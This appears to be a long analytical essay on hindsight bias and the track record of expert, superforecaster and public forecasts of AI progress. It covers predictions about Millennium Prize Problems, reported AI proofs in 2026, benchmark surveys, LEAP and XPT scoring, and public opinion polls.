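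Bernstein and colleagues report that warning people about the bias does not remove it, and Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller effects in studies that had tried to reduce it. Salmen and colleagues had more success by asking the same people for two estimates. At first, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 58.9%. When the researchers asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.2%. That drop was as large as the usual bias, so people may be able to correct for what they know when asked for both estimates.

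The bias also disappears if people learn that the outcome they heard about was false, but that doesn't help when the outcome is real. In one experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe, people who received the correct answer three times showed more bias than people who received it once. They attribute this to competition between a strong memory of the answer and a weak memory of one's own guess. Most people never write down what they expect of AI, and then hear about its achievements many times.

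A surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias. Yopchick and Kim told participants about a fictional battle in which one side had better-disciplined troops. Participants who learned that this side had lost underestimated how likely the defeat seemed to people who did not know the result. People might similarly exaggerate how unforeseeable an astonishing AI result was.

### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

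In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September of that year, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting survey, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public gave similar answers, as did superforecasters, who have a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

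The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Spreading the median expert's 20% chance evenly over the period to the end of 2030 gives a rough estimate of what that expert expected in the near term, which is a chance of about 4% in the first year.

How the question resolves also depends on its rules, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Clay Institute has to report that someone has solved the problem, and most of a panel of five mathematicians have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute will not recognise a solution until two years after publication, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "No", even though AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster,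 had noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

A stricter question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It counts only a result that AI reaches on its own and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes. The median answer was 2035, but only about 20 people had answered. isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users an easier question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which did not mention independence or journals. In about November 2025, the 230 people who had answered put the chance at 38%.

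### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The AI proved that they can. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that an unreleased model took 88 hours and that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians accepted the 166-page proof as correct but struggled to learn anything from it.

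OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

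On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and announced the next day that the proof was valid.

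### Reasons recorded before and explanations offered after

The LEAP forecasters explained their answers in writing, so we can compare what doubters thought in 2025 with what people say now. Many doubters wrote that a Millennium Problem would require "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and some thought AI would first need an entirely new architecture. One expert in the field wrote that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Others pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or relied on the two-year rule.

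The doubts based on the two-year rule were sound and still are. The doubts about AI's abilities were wrong, either because the problems didn't require deep new ideas or because AI can come up with such ideas. Alpöge's account supports the second explanation, at least partly. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He says one of Claude's suggestions was enough to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

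Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, mentions a suggestion that if AI solved a problem sooner than expected, perhaps "the problem was easier than expected". This explanation doesn't involve misremembering, since it acknowledges that the result was a surprise, but it attributes the surprise to the problem, so nobody has to change their mind about AI. Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms may be too.

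Another explanation is that mathematics suits AI because proofs are easy to check. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many of the more optimistic LEAP forecasters had already written in 2025 that mathematics is verifiable and clearly structured. But the result was not obvious to the panel, whose median forecast for 2030 was only 20%. Mathematics was just as easy to check in 2023, when Metaculus asked whether AI would solve one of the problems before July 2025 (*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 2023). The forecast ended at 0.1%, and AI did not solve one in time. Checkability may explain why AI mastered mathematics before other fields, but not why this happened in 2026.

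### Who was surprised, and who saw it coming

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who already thought that AI might soon start to improve itself, wrote that the Riemann proof came as a huge surprise to most people, despite everything AI had done in mathematics that year. Earlier statements support him. In September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050. A few days before it, the forecast on Metaculus was still a date in 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

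Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has one of the best claims to have seen something like this coming. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not DeepMind, solved it about 20 months after he spoke, close to the date he had suggested. His forecast was still much better than that of the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

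Yudkowsky made a different claim, that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. At least one earlier statement supports this. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. But people can name a warning sign without predicting when it will appear, and Yudkowsky himself pointed out that forecasters had not expected this one until 2035.

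Häggström also misremembered a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander, which he had meant to cite as an early example of someone discussing an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. When he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about another famous problem, P versus NP, and had imagined an AI with near-infinite data and computing power. This differs slightly from what Fischhoff and Beyth measured, because Häggström was not recalling his own forecast. But he had remembered the post as closer to recent events than it was, and he found out only because he could reread it.

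### How vanished surprise slows revision

In a 1982 passage quoted in the online essay *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff explained that hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from events. People test their beliefs against events, and if they underestimate how much an event surprised them, they test those beliefs too leniently and see little reason to change them.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 90% chance that it is on a slow one. On the fast path, AI would have a 40% chance of solving a famous problem in a given year, and on the slow path a 2% chance. If AI then solves one, she should become 69% confident in the fast path. But if she misremembers the slow-path chance as 30%, because it now seems obvious that AI would solve the problem, her confidence will rise only to 13%.

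The error builds up over time. If such results are independent, she should be 98% confident in the fast path after two of them. With the false memory, she will be only 32% confident after five. Because each result will seem to fit what she already believed, she will keep wrongly expecting slow progress.

Her revision would be legitimate if she said that the slow view *should* have allowed a 30% chance. That would be like learning from Deep Blue that chess does not require general intelligence. But she would then have to admit that she had misjudged how hard the problem was for AI, and ask what else she had misjudged, as Soares did. Because of hindsight bias, she believes she made no mistake and sees no need to do either.

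### Surprise that people voiced loudly

The main objection to applying this to AI is that people did not quietly absorb the Riemann proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects to look back on it as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit. Häggström described mathematicians as being in shock. Within about a week, bettors on prediction markets raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought that this was an overreaction, though he also thought the earlier estimate had been too low.

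The objection is convincing for the weeks after the proof and for people who follow the subject closely. It fits the laboratory finding that a surprising enough outcome can reverse hindsight bias. But Fischhoff and Beyth found their strong effect after three to six months, and by early December people had had only about two weeks to forget. Shock at a proof of the most famous problem in mathematics is also weak evidence about smaller advances, which attract less comment and leave no vivid memory of surprise. People who felt they had known all along also had less reason to write about it, so those who spoke up are not a random sample.

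It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled study of hindsight bias about AI progress. The classic experiments on the bias used historical events, clinical cases, presidential trips and almanac questions. Press comments are no substitute for such a study, because they rarely include both a person's original forecast and their later memory of it.

LEAP's records would make such a test possible. In 2025 the survey collected forecasts on the Millennium Problems from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Without warning the same people or letting them look up their answers, researchers could ask them to recall those forecasts and their forecasts of how much electricity AI will use in 2030, which nobody can yet check. If people overestimated their earlier mathematical forecasts much more than their electricity forecasts, hindsight bias would be a better explanation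 than ordinary forgetting.

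## Have experts' forecasts been too slow?

Many AI researchers and professional forecasters have written down their predictions about AI, so anyone can check them without relying on memory. Since 2021, their forecasts about language, programming and mathematics have mostly proved too slow. But researchers who made forecasts in 2016 were about right on average, and the forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated climate technology.

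### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. She received 352 replies. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could manage it within a year if it chose to.

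Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers six and a half years later. He judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones, compared with the nine or so the researchers had expected by then. Because some of the wording was vague, he thought the true number could be from seven to 15.

He then calculated a Brier score, which measures how close probabilities came to what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, her score on it is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not, and her overall score is the average. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, so the whole calculation fits in a small table:

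| Forecast | Milestones | Reached by 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Levermore's original figure was 0.19. The score rose because he decided that AI could already explain its moves in a computer game, which the researchers had thought unlikely so soon. He also reversed his verdict on the game StarCraft, but that didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the milestone was met.

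To test whether the researchers had been too slow or too fast overall, Levermore recalculated their score as if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and got 0.26. When he instead assumed they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, he got 0.29. Both scores were worse than the one for their actual forecasts.

A score of 0.21 is not much better than always saying 50%. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 knew that 31% would be the right share. The researchers did have some idea of which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. His shuffle was unlucky, since the average over all possible shuffles, with his rounding, is about 0.27.

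The forecasts were good on average, but some were too slow and others too fast. Five of the six milestones that AI reached despite a 10% forecast involved language or code, such as transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Most of these forecasts were actually between 10% and 49%, so rounding them down to 10% makes them look slower than they were. The four milestones that AI had missed despite a 50% forecast were folding laundry and playing StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari games.

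Levermore also could not score the longest-range forecasts. The median researcher expected AI to need 50 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. AI took ten years, if one counts the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The same researchers had given this a 10% chance of happening within ten years.

### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead on two benchmarks, the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from competitions for the best US high-school mathematicians. When MATH came out that January, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, and the test's creators thought that making models bigger would not be enough for substantial progress.

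According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%, which they had thought very unlikely. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues were more pessimistic than he was. His belief about his colleagues is hard to check because few researchers had published forecasts.

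He did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he forecast scores for July 2023, assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so one was slightly lower than he expected and the other somewhat higher. Two results are too few to show that he had become well calibrated, but he no longer had a large bias towards slow progress.

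### Forecasting things that had already happened

In summer 2022 Grace repeated her survey with the same questions and got 738 usable responses. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median forecasts from both surveys with what AI had done by 2023. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers had expected and six that came later. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine that came earlier and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

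Some of the milestones that experts forecast in the 2022 survey had already happened. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019. Respondents also expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but it had done so in 2021.

A researcher asked when AI will do something it can already do might reasonably assume that she has misunderstood the question. To avoid this problem, Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for them were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

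He suspects that respondents chose waiting times that sounded reasonable, such as "about five years" for a task that seems hard but not impossible, whatever year it is. If they had chosen purely in this way, their forecast dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey. If they had a date in mind and learned nothing new, their dates would not have changed. The median milestone's date moved by three years.

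This is some evidence that the dates experts predict move later as time passes, but only 45 of the respondents had also answered in 2016, so Alexander was mostly comparing one group of researchers with another.

His comparison also suggests that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. If experts always say that moderately hard tasks are five to ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate whenever a breakthrough happens to come five to ten years later. Experts gave similar answers in 2022, a few months before a breakthrough.

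### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Later in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked them about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It included short-term questions to test whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long term. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

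| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens, so one such result would prove little. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They were not independent, because better language models improved all of the scores, so the record is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters were still clearly further off than the experts.

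That does not make the experts better forecasters in general. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

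Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI gives the figures behind their good record on benchmarks:

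| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

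Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from their written explanations that some had judged the test hard without working out how fast scores were rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. These forecasters may have judged AI's hacking ability correctly, since they were predicting how companies would behave.

The forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was much worse, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which respondents had given a 30% chance of happening.

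Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks the group expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. If the group was about right on benchmarks, most other people's expectations were probably too slow.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025, so many of its forecasts are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers might consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, and staff at leading AI companies and policy organisations. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. The panellists answer new questions every month, usually giving low, middle and high estimates.

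In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

LEAP's fourth survey asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 33% for the end of 2030. AI matched that score soon after the survey closed. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

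Todd looked at other forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI in 4% of their work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

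His count is probably biased towards slow forecasts. Anyone who scores forecasts for 2030 in 2026 can identify some that were too slow, because AI has already passed them, but can't identify any that were too fast until 2030. This bias does not affect the 2025 survey, where every benchmark forecast came due on the same date, and the FrontierMath forecast was still wrong.

One of LEAP's best-known results is harder to score. In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to predict whether the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert gave "rapid" a 23% chance, which appeared to be a forecast of progress itself but was a forecast of other people's opinions. After critics objected, Murphy and colleagues revised their paper and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

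*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes another criticism, that even the slow option included more progress than some optimists expect. It cites a Wall Street forecast that general-purpose household robots are about a decade away. A panellist who expected less progress than the slow option described had no way to say so.

### How forecasters changed their minds

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports when AI researchers expected unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they gave a 50% chance by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the forecast made little more than a year before.

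Forecast dates for individual tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks on both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later between 2022 and 2023, with an average change of one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the expected wait for the average task had shortened by more than two years. But Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and the 2023 respondents expected 15 of them later than the 2016 panel had, so the shift after ChatGPT's release had only partly reversed the earlier move toward later dates.

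The answers also depended heavily on the question's wording. Half the respondents named the year by which something had a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. In 2023, the first group expected machines that could do every task in 17 years, and the second group in 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys, but wording alone does not explain the shift. Grace and colleagues used both versions in both surveys, and even the second group in 2023 expected an earlier date than the combined panel of 2022.

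In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task but 2116 for every *occupation*, nearly 70 years later. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so many respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. The 2047 date therefore doesn't measure what AI researchers believe to within a few years.

LEAP has better evidence of individuals changing their minds, because it asked the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists predicted how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*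 (2026) compared the answers of people who completed both surveys:

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved most, and about half of the gap between them and the experts disappeared. This is the direction one would expect if they had noticed that their forecasts were too slow, as their XPT forecasts were. But the change was small. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one, and 11% fell by more than one. The scale also measures impact, so a participant could become much more impressed by AI's abilities without changing her answer.

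LEAP's latest survey, in June and July 2026, does not extend this comparison because it covered disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The only answers to repeated questions therefore date from before the autumn's mathematical proofs.

Forecasters who already expected very fast progress have also brought their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues discussed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, although progress had been slower than the scenario's other numerical predictions. Lifland and colleagues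 now think it likely that in 2027 a company will prefer a team of AI researchers to the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

A forecaster who makes a long run of revisions in the same direction has probably been reacting too weakly to each piece of news. If she expects next year's news to make her raise a probability, she already has a reason to raise it today, so a good forecaster's future revisions should be unpredictable.

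*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. But they all reacted to the same events, so this is weaker evidence of a bias towards late dates than it might seem. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 before moving them earlier in 2026, so revisions have not all gone one way.

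### What researchers say about past progress

Nearly all these questions are about the future. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the past, which is closer to the question of whether people notice how far AI has come. They asked which area of AI each respondent had worked in longest, and whether progress there had been faster in the first or second half of that time:

| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
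|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

A clear majority said each time that progress had sped up. This counts against the idea that researchers have become so used to progress that they think it is slowing. It is weaker evidence that they know how much progress there has been, since the observer in the toy model could still tell when the pace changed despite a badly shifted baseline. The answers also can't be scored, because nobody has an independent measure of how fast each area progressed over each person's career.

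The share of respondents who saw an acceleration was lower in 2023 than in 2016, even though ChatGPT had come out in between. That might be a sign of habituation, or it might reflect who answered. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, and each respondent judged their own field. Someone who had worked for years on robots might well have seen less acceleration than someone who worked on language.

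Answers to another of their questions suggest that researchers' forecasts did not fully reflect their own views of past progress. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who thinks their area has covered a third of the distance in ten years should expect the rest to take 20 more years at the same speed.

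By this method, the median researcher's area was 19 years from human level, even if progress did not accelerate. Most thought it was accelerating, which would bring the date closer. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked directly about machines that could do every task, the answer was 24 years. The difference is not large, and the hardest tasks should take longer than a typical area of research. Still, the researchers' own account of past progress gave them no reason to forecast slower progress than a straight-line projection.

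### Why the forecasts were too slow

**Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying, usually by assuming it grows by a fixed amount each period. Suppose AI could do half-hour tasks seven months ago and can do one-hour tasks now. Someone who adds half an hour every seven months will expect three-hour tasks after another 28 months. If the task length doubles every seven months instead, it will reach 16 hours by then.

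Todd says he made a version of this mistake with benchmarks, because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, show the effect more clearly because they have no upper limit. On MATH, the superforecasters expected the score to rise from 7% to 13%, which would have doubled the odds of a correct answer. The score actually rose to 50%, which multiplied the odds by 13.

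Growth bias explains why the same forecasters could expect too little progress in AI and too much in hydrogen, which had no steep growth curve to underestimate. It explains less about the revenue forecasts. According to Epoch AI, many respondents to the 2025 survey correctly treated growth as exponential, multiplying current revenue by two or three. Their forecasts were too low because they didn't foresee that growth would speed up, and revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

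Todd describes the same problem. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

Caution could also have made forecasts too low, especially among superforecasters. Many XPT questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so people who expected little change did well on them. The same habit would make their forecasts too low when a field was moving quickly. Discussion could have spread this caution. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post looked up the XPT forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, and found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their figures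 after talking to them. Both groups ended up between $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted that training runs would pass $1 billion by 2025.

But general caution cannot explain forecasts of faster progress than actually occurred. The superforecasters were closer to the truth than the experts on climate technology, which fits with caution, though they still expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. The 2016 researchers were also too optimistic about robots and games.

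Experts' forecasts may seem too slow partly because of the questions they were asked. New benchmarks consist of problems that current models get wrong, so scores can only rise, and companies tune their models to raise them. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so a forecaster who underestimates the score may not have underestimated how useful AI is to researchers. The 2016 survey covered a wider mix of tasks, and its forecasts were not too slow on average.

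This cannot be the main explanation, though, because forecasters made some of their largest errors on things other than benchmarks. Revenue came in at nearly twice the forecast, and companies do not choose how much their customers spend in the way that test designers choose problems. The famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 were not designed around the weaknesses of current models either.

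Baselines affected some forecasts, but usually because forecasters had an outdated idea of the present. The 2022 researchers predicted that AI would master poker and Python programs in years after it had already done so. In the 2025 survey, some respondents worked from a SWE-bench score of 55% when o3 had already reached about 72%. The survey also gave respondents a company revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which partly dated from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the error.

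LEAP had a similar problem. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours AI would assist in 2030, they told panellists that the current share was 2%, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, nine times the figure they had seen. The newer midpoint would have led them to about 37% if they were thinking in multiples, but would not have changed their forecast if they simply thought 18% sounded plausible.

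Someone with a shifted baseline misremembers what earlier AI could do, for example by thinking GPT-4 could do half-hour jobs, and would need records from the time to correct the mistake. Lovely had a different problem in 2024, which was being out of date about the present. Recent news can correct that kind of mistake, such as thinking AI still can't play poker. None of these surveys asked forecasters what earlier systems could do, so they provide evidence of outdated knowledge but almost none about shifted memories.

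The errors are consistent with forecasters expecting fairly similar progress in every domain. They underestimated progress in language, programming, mathematics and revenue, where it was unusually fast, and overestimated it in household robots, computer games, hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Alexander found something similar within the 2022 survey. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). The milestone they expected soonest was beating the best humans at Angry Birds, which AI had still not done when he wrote.

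A shifted baseline could make people underestimate progress in the fields where AI has improved most, but it would not make them overestimate progress on laundry. Getting used to AI therefore cannot fully explain the errors. People who expected a moderate pace everywhere would make both errors without misremembering anything.

Forecasters have corrected their errors after seeing results, but they have not always applied those corrections to new questions. Steinhardt's forecasts went from far too low to about right in a year, and Todd says his became more accurate after he adopted the faster trend at the end of 2025. Yet Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers,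 the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

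## What public surveys over time show

Polls rarely ask the public for forecasts that can be scored later. LEAP did, and its public sample expected slower progress than the experts did. Most polls measure how fast people think AI is moving, how worried they are about it, whether they use it, or what they believe it can do. These measures can move in different directions, though news reports often treat them as a single attitude towards AI.

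### Concern, awareness and use

The longest yearly series on concern comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the results since 2021. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how many adults had heard a lot about AI, and their companion report, *Americans and AI 2026*, shows how many had used ChatGPT. The table combines the three series.

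| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Had heard a lot about AI | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 48% | 44% |

Concern rose by 15 points over five years, and 14 of those points came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. Concern has hardly changed since, though the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

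The Gallup and Bentley University survey asks whether AI does more harm than good, and its results look quite different. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% said "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

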